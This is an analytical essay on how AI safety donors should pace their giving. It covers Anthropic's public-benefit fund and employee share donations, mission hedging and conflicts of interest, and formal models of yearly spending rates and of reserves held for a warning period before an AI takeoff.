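The fund is the newest of these. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5 per cent of its shares to the fund in October, subject to stockholder approval. Eight days later, Anthropic reported in its listing documents that it had contributed 846.8 million shares, without mentioning a vote, according to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Until the board approves a governance structure, it will decide what the fund pays for.

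Very little of this may reach independent AI safety work. Anthropic said its research on safety and interpretability would stay inside the company because that work also has commercial value. Its example of a use for the fund was helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. It also ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. Adding the fund's $70 billion to the money available for AI safety would therefore count money that Anthropic has offered mainly for other purposes.

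The fund could still grow faster than the share price. The board may give the fund up to another 2 per cent of the company each time the price holds 50 per cent above the last milestone, starting from the offering price. The first milestone is $124.50, and the price has to close above it on at least 90 of 120 trading days. At that price the fund's original shares would be worth about $105 billion. If the board added the full 2 per cent, worth about $45 billion, a 50 per cent rise in the share price would have more than doubled the fund. This supports Carol N's claim that philanthropic money will grow faster than investments in AI, though only for the causes the fund chooses to support.

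Staff donations may do more for AI safety. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that about half of Anthropic's employees take part in its matching programme, and that early employees could get three dollars in matching for every dollar they gave. The company matches gifts with non-voting shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these generally convert to ordinary shares when sold to an unrelated buyer. A charity that receives them should therefore be able to sell them on the stock market.

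In October 2025, OpenAI announced that its foundation would commit $25 billion to health research and technical work on AI resilience, meaning protection against the harms of AI. Olson valued the foundation's 26 per cent stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion, but that looks out of date. Fortune (2026) gave the company's last valuation as $852 billion, which would make the stake worth about $220 billion if it is still 26 per cent. The foundation could therefore give far more than it has promised, but it could also spend most of the $25 billion on curing diseases.

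Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy across all causes. Pollard found reasons to doubt that the money will arrive soon. The historian Benjamin Soskis told him that few technology executives have managed to give their fortunes away. Adam Nash, who runs the donor-advised fund company Daffy, expects AI workers to give faster than earlier generations because they can already see the effects of AI. Nash's company makes its money from such gifts. Soskis's view rests on a long record, but none of the donors in it thought the world might change completely within five years.

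People who plan to give later may also change their minds. Forethought suggests that they could guard against this by irrevocably giving their money to an independent foundation bound by a constitution. A donor planning around the Anthropic founders' $112 billion should assume that some of it will arrive late or not at all.

### Selling lab equity to give now

Before the listing, some people in the field urged employees of AI companies to sell most of the shares they meant to donate and give the money away immediately. They expected that new donors would use up the best opportunities within a year or two, and that early grants would gain value faster than the shares.

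Anthropic's staff had a chance to do this in February 2026, when Caproasia reported a sale of employees' shares at the $380 billion valuation. Shares that sold for $1 million then would have been worth roughly $3 million at November's offering price, allowing for the new shares issued in between. An employee who kept them probably can't give most of them away until spring 2027. Assuming each doubling of the field's spending halves the value of the next dollar, selling in February was the better choice if the field spends more than three times as much in spring 2027 as in February 2026. The spending listed in the funders' bulletin roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026, so selling and keeping the shares may be about equally good, despite the rise in the share price.

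Matching gifts can easily be the deciding factor. If a company matches gifts of shares three to one, a $1 million gift becomes $4 million. If the company doesn't match cash and an early employee sells the shares first, charity loses the $3 million match, on top of any tax on the sale. Someone in that position should usually donate the shares directly as soon as the rules allow, and sell only those the match doesn't cover.

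Donors who wait can also learn which projects are best, so they need a smaller investment return to justify waiting. Suppose a donor thinks $1 for its favourite project today does as much good as $1.70 for the same project next year. If it could fund only that project, it would need a 70 per cent return to justify waiting. But it may know of a better project by next year, so $1.40 to spend on any project might be worth as much to it as $1.70 for today's favourite. It would then need a return of only 40 per cent. Few investments reliably offer that much, and the donor would still have to allow for a crash.

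### Mission hedging

Mission hedging means holding assets that pay most when the problem a donor cares about is at its worst. A donor worried about a sudden takeoff might buy AI shares because a takeoff would probably make AI companies more valuable just when safety work was most urgent. The donor accepts having less money if AI progress slows, because money would then matter less. Cotra's suggestion of owning chip companies is a narrower version that protects a reserve against rising computing prices.

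In a hypothetical example, a donor has $100 million and thinks fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. AI shares would turn the money into $300 million if progress is fast and leave it at $100 million if progress is slow. Ordinary shares would turn it into $200 million either way, so both investments double the money on average. If a dollar does four times as much good when progress is fast, investing in AI shares does as much good on average as spending $650 million when progress is slow, or (4 × 300 + 100) / 2. The equivalent figure for ordinary shares is $500 million.

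The calculation assumes that the donor can spend all the money in time. But AI shares may grow most in a very sudden takeoff, which leaves the fewest months to spend the gains. If the donor could spend only $100 million before the warning period ended, AI shares would produce the equivalent of $250 million and ordinary shares $300 million. AI shares would do worse because their extra gains would come in a future where the donor couldn't spend them, and the donor would have less money in the other future.

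Other donors also weaken the hedge, since most of their wealth is in AI companies. If their gains meant that a dollar did no more good in a fast takeoff than in a slow one, the two portfolios would be equal at $200 million. If a dollar did less good in the fast case, ordinary shares would be better. The case for mission hedging therefore depends on whether money will still be scarce in a fast takeoff, after other AI investors have become rich. It may well not be scarce for a large funder of mainstream safety research, but mission hedging looks much better for someone who funds work that the new donors ignore.

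### Lab equity, listed AI shares or cash

Anthropic's listing has narrowed the difference between lab equity and other AI shares, but shares under a lock-up are still of little use in an emergency. If a warning came in February 2027, an investor could sell Nvidia shares that day, while Anthropic's founders might have to wait until November to sell most of theirs. A donor with cash could pay for urgent projects during those months and ask the founders to take over the funding once they could sell.

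Listed shares have sometimes produced large returns too. According to an informal calculation from 2025, someone who bought Nvidia shares in January 2021, matching their own money with an equal loan, would have made about 40 times their original stake. But Nvidia was chosen in hindsight, and borrowing adds risk. When a loan pays for half the purchase, a 50 per cent fall in the shares wipes out the investor's own money, even if they later recover.

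AI safety funding is too concentrated. Most of the money that may go to the field depends on the price of Anthropic's shares, and the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX in 2022 showed donors and charities the danger of relying on a single fortune. An 80 per cent fall would reduce the $105 billion in the first section's tally to $21 billion. A donor who had kept $1 billion in cash or government bonds would then supply a much larger share of the field's money, and could keep good organisations open while other funders cut back.

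Carol N's reasoning implies that the best asset for a donor is one that does well when other donors are poor. This gives a funder with no AI shares a reason to hesitate before buying many, and an Anthropic employee a reason to sell some even if the expected return is high. A funder should keep the money it would need in the first weeks of a warning period in cash or something close to it, because whatever caused the warning may also be pushing share prices down.

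Where donors keep their money also limits how they can use it. A donor-advised fund gives an immediate tax deduction in the United States, but its money can generally go only to tax-deductible charities, which can do a limited amount of lobbying and can't support candidates. Pollard notes that Anthropic works with several providers of these funds. An Anthropic employee who puts every share into one permanently rules out most political giving, so anyone who may want to support candidates would need to keep some money outside the fund.

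### The rising price of political influence

Investment returns may help less with political work, because opponents' money grows too. According to one informal estimate from 2025, AI safety advocates were spending only about $10 million a year to influence US policy. Figures in the AI industry had announced plans to spend more than $100 million against regulation. If both sides' money grew tenfold, the ratio between them would stay the same. The advocates would then gain no influence from their returns, assuming influence depends on how much each side spends relative to the other.

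Some things campaigns buy, such as good lobbyists and television advertising in a close race, are in fixed supply, so they cost more when both sides have more to spend. Money may also have less effect once voters care strongly about AI, since politicians will follow public opinion whoever is paying. Relationships and small laws that advocates have already secured would keep their value. For example, a legislator who suddenly needs advice is likely to call someone they already know.

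The new philanthropic money will crowd political work more slowly than research, because neither Anthropic's fund nor money already in donor-advised funds can pay for political work. A donor who can give politically may therefore find good opportunities for longer than Carol N's model implies, though at higher prices. Olson reports that the Trump White House has sharply criticised effective altruism, a movement with close ties to some of Anthropic's founders and staff, so groups that want to persuade Republicans may prefer money unconnected to Anthropic.

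### Profiting from AI companies

Some donors object on principle to making money from a technology that they think could kill everyone. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind Coefficient Giving, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit last year so they wouldn't profit personally, a spokesperson told the New York Times. This answers the charge of personal greed, but the nonprofit will still have more to give if Anthropic does well.

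That creates a conflict of interest for any funder with a large stake. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's listing documents to mean that the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. A funder that owns the shares would gain from the process that some of its grantees are trying to slow down. If it funded a successful campaign for strict limits on AI research, its budget might shrink. Its staff might never consciously favour the company, but they would know which grants could cost the funder money.

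How a donor gets its shares has some effect on how much the purchase helps Anthropic. Investors who bought in the offering gave money to Anthropic, which kept about 98 per cent of the proceeds. Someone who now buys a share from an employee pays only the employee, but more buyers raise the share price, which helps Anthropic when it next raises money. Stein-Perlman's view that such investments barely affect the pace of AI seems reasonable for a $1 billion donor buying into a $1.5 trillion company, though the investment could affect the donor's own judgement much more.

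Complete separation is hard because an ordinary index fund holds shares in many AI companies. A funder can at least keep its stake in each company small enough that no single grant could noticeably change its wealth. It can also publish what it owns so that grantees and legislators can judge its advice for themselves.

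## Calculating how much to spend each year

A donor can decide whether to save the next dollar by comparing investment growth with marginal value, but this comparison doesn't show how much to save in total. Because spending has diminishing returns in any period, the best plan is usually to spend some now and some later. Researchers have calculated this split for AI safety several times since 2020, and their answers range from spending nothing to spending 35 per cent of capital a year.

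### A two-period example

In this invented example, a donor has 100 units of money and two occasions to give it, now and during a takeoff. The donor spends *x* now, and the other 100 − *x* grows by a factor *g*. There is a probability *s* that the takeoff leaves no time to spend the savings. The good done on each occasion is the square root of the money spent, so four times as much money does twice as much good. The donor wants the *x* that maximises

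√*x* + (1 − *s*)√(*g*(100 − *x*))

At the best split, moving one more dollar in either direction gains nothing. That happens when

(100 − *x*)/*x* = (1 − *s*)²*g*

Suppose savings triple and there is an even chance of being too late. The right-hand side is then 0.75, so the donor should save 75 cents for every dollar it spends now. That means spending about 57% of its money and saving 43%. Each of the other rows in the table changes one assumption.

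| Growth of savings (*g*) | Chance of being too late (*s*) | Added later by other donors | Best amount to spend now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 50% | 0 | 57 |
| 3 times | 80% | 0 | 89 |
| 10 times | 50% | 0 | 29 |
| 3 times | 50% | 300 | 100 |

Raising the chance of being too late to 80 per cent has a large effect because the formula squares the chance of being in time. When returns grow with the square root of spending, spending must fall to a quarter before the next dollar becomes twice as valuable. The donor therefore has to cut its savings substantially before the last dollar saved is worth the risk.

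Tenfold growth favours saving because the donor gets ten times as many dollars. The advantage is less than tenfold, though, because each dollar does less good when they all arrive together.

In the last row, other donors give nothing now and 300 during the takeoff. If the donor spends all 100 now, its last dollar does 0.050 units of good. If it saved that dollar instead, the resulting $3 would do 0.043 units on average, because others would already be spending 300. The donor should therefore save nothing, and this holds as long as the others add at least 225. Dickens (2020), in *Giving now vs. later for existential risk*, found the same pattern in a set of simple models. Giving later looked better when nobody else was spending and the community of donors wasn't growing, but more outside spending made giving now look better.

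The example assumes that a given sum does as much good during a takeoff as it does today. If AI labour doubled that good, the right-hand side of the formula would be four times as large. With threefold growth and an even chance of being too late, the best amount to spend now would drop from 57 to 25. Doubling the investment return instead would lower it only to 40. A saver should therefore care more about what money will buy in a takeoff than about an equally large improvement in returns.

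The same formula gives the growth in savings that each side of the 2026 dispute has to assume, if there is an even chance of being too late and there are no other donors. MacAskill's 5 per cent is the best amount only if savings grow 76-fold, or 19-fold if money does twice as much good in a takeoff. Both figures are within the 10 to 100 times that Forethought thinks plausible. The 30 to 50 per cent that Carol N favours corresponds to growth of 4 to 9 times, if money does the same good in a takeoff as now. But if other donors hold another 100 in the same shares and can't give any of it yet, these amounts double, up to the full 100.

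The square root is also a guess. Stein-Perlman's estimate that doubling the field's spending halves the value of the next dollar implies a logarithm instead. For a donor who funds the field alone, investment growth would then not affect how much to spend now. With an even chance of being too late, the best amount to spend now is 67, whether savings triple or grow a hundredfold. Growth still increases the good the donor does, but by the same amount however much the donor saves.

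The donor doesn't have to get the split exactly right. In the first row of the table, spending anything from 30 to 80 now does at least 96 per cent as much good as spending 57. Spending everything now, however, does 24 per cent less good, and spending nothing now does 35 per cent less.

### Dickens's model of spending by decade

A two-period example can't produce a yearly spending rate. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens, 2021) got closer with a model that covers two centuries. This is the older model mentioned earlier, which assigns a value to the capital left after AGI.

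All AI safety donors in the model act together. Once a decade they choose how much of their capital to spend on safety research, and they invest the rest. They don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed to make it safe. If they have paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives, they survive and their welfare equals the logarithm of their remaining capital. Otherwise, everyone dies and welfare is zero.

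With a median AGI date of 2050, about thirty years away at the time, the best spending rate peaks at roughly 3 per cent of capital a year. With a median one decade away, the best rate is 5 per cent a year for that decade, then 1 to 2 per cent if AGI still hasn't come. With a median a century away, the best plan is to spend nothing for fifty years and about 1 per cent a year after that.

These rates are low for people who may die soon. In the one-decade case, the donors still hold more than half their money when the probability that AGI has arrived reaches 50%. They keep it because the model assigns value to money left over after AGI arrives. In an earlier draft, Dickens gave leftover capital no value and only minimised the chance of extinction. In that version, the donors spent a much larger share each decade. When returns were low and AGI was near, they spent everything they had left in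 or just before the decade of greatest danger.

The logarithm also creates a technical problem. Welfare in the model is the chance of survival multiplied by the logarithm of capital, so the unit of money affects how much is worth spending to survive, though it shouldn't. Suppose the donors have $1 billion and a 50 per cent chance of survival. If they count in dollars, spending half the money lowers the logarithm by about 3 per cent, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival to 52 per cent. If they count in millions of dollars, the logarithm falls by 10 per cent, and the chance of survival has to reach 56 per cent.

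Dickens called the model a toy model and drew the modest conclusion that shorter timelines call for faster spending. Both versions of the model support this conclusion, so it is more trustworthy than the figure of 3 or 5 per cent.

### Cook and Corlouer's model

In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, asked how a single funder in charge of all AI safety money could maximise the chance that AGI goes well. At its simplest, their model has three equations:

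*M*′ = *rM* − *x*

*R*′ = *x*^*η*

*U* = ∫ *p*(*t*) × 1 / (1 + e^(−*l*(*R*(*t*) − *R*₀))) d*t*

In the first equation, capital *M* grows at the rate *r* and shrinks by *x*, the amount the funder spends each year. In the second, the stock of safety research *R* grows each year by *x* to the power *η*. In the third, *p*(*t*) is the probability that AGI arrives at time *t*, and the fraction is the chance that it goes well if it arrives then. The integral averages this chance over all possible dates, and the funder looks for the spending plan that maximizes this average, *U*.

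Cook and Corlouer set *η* at 0.3, so doubling a year's research budget produces only 23 per cent more research that year. This strongly favours steady spending. Ignoring investment returns, a funder who spends 10 units a year for ten years gets five times as much research as one who spends all 100 in the tenth year.

The fraction in the third equation traces an S-shaped curve. The chance of success rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again as it approaches 100 per cent. The steepness is set by *l* and the midpoint by *R*₀. An extra unit of research raises the chance of success by *l* times the chance of success times the chance of failure. The increase is about 0.04*l* when the chance of success is 4 per cent and 0.25*l* when it is 50 per cent, more than six times as much. Each unit of research therefore makes the next one more valuable at the bottom of the curve.

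The full model adds influence, meaning control over how companies develop AI, whether through personal contacts or through laws. With the essay's best guesses filled in, and *y* standing for yearly spending on influence, the two stocks change as follows:

*R*′ = *x*^0.3 − 0.03*R*

*I*′ = *c*(*t*) × *y*^0.2 × *I*^0.3 − 0.25*I*

The last term in each line is depreciation. Research loses 3 per cent of its value a year as AI changes, so it loses half in about 23 years. Influence loses half its value in less than three years, because a company that listens to the funder may fall behind one that doesn't. Existing influence makes new influence cheaper to gain, since people trust a funder with a good reputation.

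The factor *c*(*t*) stands for competition. As more groups try to influence AI companies, each dollar buys less influence. Cook and Corlouer guessed that a dollar in 2022 bought 60 per cent as much influence as in 2015, and that a dollar would eventually buy only 2 per cent as much. In the model, research and influence together determine how well prepared the world is, and each can partly replace the other. The model also discounts future success by 2 per cent a year, because another catastrophe might come first.

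### What the model recommends

The table gives the average share of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. Easy, medium and hard mean that AGI would have had a 25, 10 or 4 per cent chance of going well if it had arrived in 2022. The figures in brackets show how much the best schedule improves on spending a constant 4 per cent a year.

| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
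| Easy | 25% (+38%) | 18% (+18%) | 15% (+12%) |
| Medium | 30% (+39%) | 12% (+15%) | 10% (+12%) |
| Hard | 35% (+12%) | 8% (+6%) | 5–6.5% (+2%) |

The sooner AGI arrives, the faster the funder should spend, however hard the problem is. A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is near, because the funder must spend quickly to have any chance of getting off the flat bottom of the curve. If AGI is far away, a harder problem favors saving, because a larger fortune can later move the chance of success onto the steep part.

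The figures in brackets show that the highest spending rate doesn't bring the largest gain. In the hard case with a 2030 median, even the best schedule, which spends 35 per cent a year, does only 12 per cent better than the constant 4 per cent. The gains are also rough. For the medium case with a 2040 median, the essay's table gives 14.9 per cent, but its discussion gives around 30 per cent.

For comparison, the AI safety community was then spending at most 3 per cent of its capital a year. Cook and Corlouer also compared their schedules with a rule of spending what the investments earned, so that the capital stayed constant. The best schedule usually beat this rule by 5 to 15 per cent. Judging by their runs with different amounts of starting capital, a 15 per cent gain is about what a donor would get from starting with a third more money. For a donor with $1 billion, a gain of that size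 would justify several weeks of careful planning.

Later runs of the model used ranges for nearly all the inputs instead of single guesses. The best fixed spending rate was only 4 to 6 per cent a year. If the funder could change the rate once, in 2030, the best plan was about 8 per cent a year before then and 6 per cent afterwards. One likely reason for the drop is that a fixed rate has to suit every possible future, including those in which AGI is decades away. These figures are therefore probably too cautious for a donor that revises its rate as AI progresses. The runs also used few random samples.

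A second model in the same essay divides the community's resources into things that grow, such as skills and trust, and direct work that soon goes out of date. Under this model, with a 2030 median, the community should use up only 5 to 10 per cent of its growing resources each year on direct work. The main model's rate of 25 to 35 per cent measures something different. For example, a grant to train researchers counts as spending in the main model but can add to the growing resources in the second.

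### Spending after a warning

In the main results, AGI arrives without warning and any unspent money is lost. Cook and Corlouer also ran the model with the "fire alarm" described in the first section. Compared with having no alarm, spending 10 per cent of the money over six months raised *U* by 36 per cent, and spending 20 per cent over a year raised it by 56 per cent.

The alarm pushed earlier spending up, even though it gives the funder a use for savings. This result surprised Cook and Corlouer. Part of the reason may be that the funder can use only a tenth of its money after the short alarm, so it spends ten cents of each extra dollar saved in those months and loses the rest. Earlier work also becomes more useful, because doubling the existing research makes research during the alarm 23 per cent more productive. And if the last-minute work lifts the chance of success onto the steep part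 of the curve, all the earlier research adds more to that chance.

The 10 per cent was a guess that allowed for doubts about whether the alarm was real, for investments that are hard to sell and for slow payments. It is close to the share of its reserve that the donor in the first section could spend in time, which was 12 per cent through ordinary grants alone and 72 per cent if the donor could also buy AI labour. Using 72 per cent in the model would make saving far more attractive.

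Philip Trammell read the model soon after it appeared and thought its mistakes were large enough to make the numbers unreliable. In his main example, Cook and Corlouer lowered the research exponent from 0.3 to 0.05 after the alarm because they wanted spending in that period to have sharply diminishing returns. But when two periods have different exponents, the comparison between them depends on the unit used to measure money.

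The alarm's calculated effect on research productivity depends on the unit in which the funder counts money. Suppose the funder spends $400 million on research over a year, and ignore the effect of earlier research. Counted in millions, the money produces 400^0.3, or 6.0 units, in an ordinary year and 400^0.05, or 1.3 units, after the alarm. Research after the alarm is then 22 per cent as productive. If the funder counts in dollars, the figure is 0.7 per cent. If it counts in billions, the figure is 126 per cent, which means the alarm makes the same money more productive.

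Cook accepted that this part of the model was flawed. He pointed out that the main results assume no spending after an alarm, and that counting money in millions at least avoids the reversal. He proposed using one exponent throughout and multiplying the returns after the alarm by a constant, so that *x*^*η* becomes *kx*^*η*. The unit of money then no longer affects the comparison. He has not computed the corrected results.

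He also thought that if there will be many good ways to spend money after an alarm, following the main results would probably mean spending too fast, which is the opposite of what the alarm runs showed. Until someone runs the corrected model, a donor shouldn't use the 36 and 56 per cent figures to decide how much to save. The reasons the alarm might raise earlier spending are still worth taking seriously, particularly that earlier research could make later money more productive.

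### Why the two models disagree

Dickens arrived at a spending rate of 5 per cent a year for a median AGI date about a decade away, while Cook and Corlouer arrived at 25 to 35 per cent for a date about eight years away. The two-year difference can't explain why their rate is at least five times as high.

Most of the difference in spending between the two models probably comes from what the donors want. In the 2021 model, they want capital left over, and survival matters because it lets them enjoy that capital. In the 2022 model, they want only a good outcome, so any money left when AGI arrives is wasted. The earlier draft of the 2021 model is good evidence for this, since removing the value of leftover capital raised spending sharply.

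William Kiely, commenting on the 2021 model, argued that the draft had the better goal. He wrote that if safe AGI brings a future of astronomical value, the donors' remaining capital might help people start settling space slightly sooner, but that this is trivial compared with whether the future happens at all. Dickens answered that he had no firm view of the world after AGI. He had changed the goal because if money in a model can buy only safety research, the best plan will obviously be to buy a lot of it. Kiely suggested dividing the capital between causes first, then choosing a separate spending rate for each.

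That suggestion suits a donor who has already set aside $1 billion for AI safety. Some of the money might still do good after a takeoff, but the donor can add that value explicitly instead of relying on a logarithm. Using the 38 cents per dollar from the invented table of outcomes above would lower Cook and Corlouer's rates somewhat, though probably not to 5 per cent when AGI is near.

The models also make different assumptions about timing. Dickens assumed that money can buy any amount of research instantly, so his donors lose little by waiting until the dangerous decade. In the 2022 model, each year's spending has diminishing returns and influence keeps getting more expensive, both of which favour starting early. AI labour could bring research closer to Dickens's assumption, but policy work will probably stay closer to the 2022 model.

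### What the 2022 model leaves out

The model has around 40 inputs that users can set. Cook and Corlouer say they thought about each of their own guesses for at least five minutes, and sometimes no longer. Some of the ranges are very wide. Their guess for how much existing research speeds up or slows down new research is zero, with a 90 per cent range of −1.5 to 1. At −1.5, doubling the stock of research makes each dollar about a third as productive, and at 1 it makes each dollar twice as productive. They urge readers to enter their own numbers, and nobody should treat the results as a measurement.

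They thought the model's biggest weakness was that it leaves out safety research by outsiders, such as universities and AI companies. This makes no difference if outsiders do very little useful research, but if they do a great deal, the funder's own schedule hardly matters. AI companies now do much more safety research than in 2022, so the omission is probably more serious now.

The model also can't represent billions of dollars arriving from people who have never given before, because capital grows only in proportion to what the funder already has. Cook and Corlouer tried adding new funders in some early runs and doubted that it would change their advice much. In the two-period example, however, new money had the largest effect. The 20 per cent growth rate in the 2022 model may explain the difference, because it already included the new donors of the previous seven years. That rate could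 not include an inflow many times larger than the existing capital.

The model also assumes that the returns to spending stay the same over time. In 2022, funders were short of good projects and of people to assess them, but grants can ease these shortages by creating new organisations. If that happens, a big budget will be easier to spend well in later years than the model assumes. This favours saving some money, but also making the early grants that create those organisations.

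Trammell also objected to the assumption of a single funder. A donor who controls only part of the money has to consider how the others will respond. If it spends quickly, they may decide the field has enough money and save. If it saves, they may fill the gap. This makes the problem a game rather than a calculation with one best answer, which he said partly explained why his own work had reached different conclusions. Cook thought it was a reasonable simplification to treat funders who shared the goal of avoiding catastrophe as one big actor. This was more plausible when two fortunes supplied most of the money. A $1 billion donor in 2026 has to treat Cook and Corlouer's rates as advice for the whole field, then consider whether the other donors are following it.

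The field spends roughly 1 to 3 per cent a year of the capital that could go to it, largely because shareholders can't sell their shares yet. Donors whose money is available now therefore have a larger share of the early spending to do.

### Updating the 2022 inputs

Several of the inputs are now badly out of date, most obviously the AGI dates. The model depends on the number of years left until AGI, and in October 2022, medians of 2030, 2040 and 2050 were about 8, 18 and 28 years away. The first column of the results therefore now applies to someone whose median is about 2034. For a donor whose median is still 2030, less than four years away, the best spending rates would presumably be higher than 25 to 35 per cent.

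Current forecasts vary widely, and *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares several. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicts AGI in 2027, without defining the term. Daniel Kokotajlo expects AI that can take over an AI company's coding in 2028. A panel of experts and experienced forecasters, using a demanding definition of AGI, gave a median of 2050. The median on the forecasting site Metaculus, which Cook and Corlouer quoted as 2040, has since moved to about 2032.

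Recent AI progress favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the past 18 months of progress and found that nearly all of them predicted slower progress than occurred. Expert forecasters with strong records in geopolitics did worst. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to happen within six to eighteen months. Predicting the next benchmark result is different from predicting AGI, but these errors are a reason to give the panel's 2050 estimate less weight. Even a donor who accepts 2050, which is 23 to 24 years away, gets an annual spending rate of 10 to 12 per cent in the medium case.

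The estimate of capital was out of date within weeks, because more than half of the wealth behind it belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed the next month. Cook and Corlouer had assumed that about 15 per cent of the community's money, or at least $4 billion, was for AI safety. The same share of the roughly $400 billion in AI philanthropy that Asterisk's panel discussed would be $60 billion. In their model, a funder with ten times the starting capital spent at a much higher rate, because it could reach the steep part of the success curve quickly instead of saving up first.

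The table sets these changes beside the other main inputs. The last column assumes that everything else stays the same.

| Input | Guess in 2022 | Change since then | Effect on yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to the median AGI date | 8, 18 or 28 years | Many forecasts are now shorter | Raises it |
| Capital for AI safety | $4 billion | $40–100 billion, mostly not yet for sale | Raises it |
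| Growth of capital | 20% a year, falling towards 8.5% | AI shares may grow much faster | Unclear |
| Effect of doubling spending on the next dollar's value | Falls by about 40% | Stein-Perlman puts the fall at about half | Lowers it |
| Cost of influence | Rising steadily | The AI industry now spends heavily on politics | Raises it, if the cost keeps rising |
| Effect of doubling spending after a warning | 3.5% more research | AI labour may absorb far more | Probably lowers it |

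Faster growth means saving more in the two-period example, but it should mean spending more in the 2022 model, where slower growth led the funder to spend a smaller share of its capital. The shape of the success curve may explain the difference. A funder who will be very rich later can expect to get far up the curve anyway, so each extra dollar it saves is worth less. People expecting a large pay rise often spend more today for a similar reason. A donor who expects tenfold returns therefore can't assume that it should save everything.

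AI labour is the strongest reason to lower the rates. Cook and Corlouer thought that only a few researchers, perhaps inside one laboratory, could do useful work after an alarm, so extra money would hardly help. MacAskill and Davidson expect almost the opposite, and if they are right, the 2022 model greatly undervalues savings. But the original guess may be about right if companies won't sell their best models or people can't check the results fast enough.

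### Turning a forecast into a yearly budget

A donor who doesn't want to set 40 inputs can start with the method Dickens published in May 2026, which is simple enough to do by hand and assumes money will be worthless after the singularity. If Dickens knew the singularity was five years away, he would give 20 per cent of his starting wealth each year, or 10 per cent if it was ten years away. He keeps the yearly amount equal because he thinks early and late gifts both have advantages and sees no reason to favour either.

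If the two dates are equally likely, he puts half the money into each plan. He then gives 15 per cent a year for five years and 5 per cent a year for the next five. If the singularity comes after five years, a quarter of the money is still unspent, which is the price of not knowing the date. In general, the amount to give in year *T* is

*d*(*T*) = Σ *p*(*t*)/*t*, for every *t* from *T* onwards

where *p*(*t*) is the probability that the singularity comes after *t* years. With a median of seven years, he found that the method starts at about 20 per cent of initial wealth and falls from there. That is close to the rates in Cook and Corlouer's first column, from a model with almost nothing in common with theirs except that leftover money has no value.

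Suppose the donor with $1 billion thinks a takeoff is equally likely to come after 3, 6, 12 or 24 years. Under this method, the donor spends $156 million a year for the first three years, $73 million a year for the next three, $31 million a year for the six after that and about $10 million a year for the last twelve. By the end of 2029 the donor would have given $469 million, or 47 per cent, near the top of Carol N's range. If every date were twice as far away, the donor would still have given 23 per cent by then. The donor would give MacAskill's 5 per cent only if they expected the takeoff in about sixty years. No plausible forecast of the date would produce his figure, so it must depend on investment returns and on what money can buy during a takeoff.

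The method leaves out investment returns and changes in other people's donations. One reader told Dickens that returns were too important to ignore, because some AI funds had been earning enough to justify expecting 50 to 100 per cent a year. Dickens replied that he normally assumes 5 per cent after inflation, which would barely change the results. He added that shares that have done unusually well for three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards. Another reader said he expected other people's donations to increase, and that this strongly affected his own giving.

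Dickens recommends recalculating every year, which accounts for some of what the original plan leaves out. If the $1 billion donor reaches the end of 2029 without a takeoff, it has $531 million left and can drop the earliest date. The other three dates are then 3, 9 and 21 years away, and the method gives $87 million for the next year instead of the $73 million in the original plan. If the remaining money has doubled, the figure is $174 million, more than the donor was giving at the start.

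## Setting a reserve and the signals that release it

Dickens's method sets no money aside for a warning period, because it treats every year before the takeoff alike. A donor who also wants a reserve has to decide how large to make it and what evidence should trigger spending. The size depends more on how much money the field can use in the time available than on the donor's wealth.

### How much the field can use in time

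If a warning period lasts *W* months and the field can use *u* dollars a month well, the largest useful reserve is

*R* = *W* × *u*

Suppose the field uses $1 billion a year today, and AI labour lets it use five times as much during a one-year warning period. A reserve of $5 billion would then be enough even if all ordinary giving stopped, or $4 billion if giving continued. If investments triple before the warning comes, donors need to set aside only about $1.7 billion now to have the full $5 billion. That is 2 to 4 per cent of the $40 billion to $100 billion that may be available to AI safety.

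Only the length of the warning period varies in the table. The third column assumes that funders need the first month to recognise the warning and arrange payment.

| Warning period | Largest useful reserve | If the first month is lost | Amount to invest now, if it triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | $0.19 billion | Nothing | $0.06 billion |
| Three months | $1.25 billion | $0.83 billion | $0.42 billion |
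| Six months | $2.5 billion | $2.1 billion | $0.83 billion |
| One year | $5 billion | $4.6 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Two years | $10 billion | $9.6 billion | $3.3 billion |

The other input, how much the field can use in a month, is just as uncertain. *About me and Manifund*, an essay on the money about to reach AI safety, put the field's 2025 spending at only $100 million to $500 million, compared with about $10 billion a year for climate change. If AI safety could use $10 billion a year by the time of a takeoff, and AI labour again multiplied the amount by five, a one-year reserve would have to be $50 billion. Even if the field's capacity only doubled each year from $1 billion, the reserve needed three years from now would be $40 billion, or about $13 billion invested today. A donor should therefore redo the calculation every year.

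MacAskill's draft would hold back far more than this. It would keep 95 per cent of the available capital, or $38 billion to $95 billion, which would become $114 billion to $285 billion if it tripled. To use that in a one-year warning period, the field would have to spend at more than a hundred times its present rate. Even $114 billion is well above the $67 billion a year that Anthropic's customers together were paying in the third quarter of 2026.

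If a reserve holds more than the field can absorb in time, the value of the excess depends on what the world is like after the takeoff. In the earlier table of invented outcomes, a dollar left over after the takeoff did 38 per cent as much good as a dollar granted today.

### Sizing a reserve for an unknown warning period

A donor has to choose the size before knowing how long the warning will last. Let *v* be the good that a dollar set aside today does if the field can use it in time, and *l* the good it does if it is left over, both compared with a grant today and both including investment growth. If *P* is the chance that the warning period lasts long enough to use the next dollar, holding that dollar is better than giving it now when

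*P* > (1 − *l*) / (*v* − *l*)

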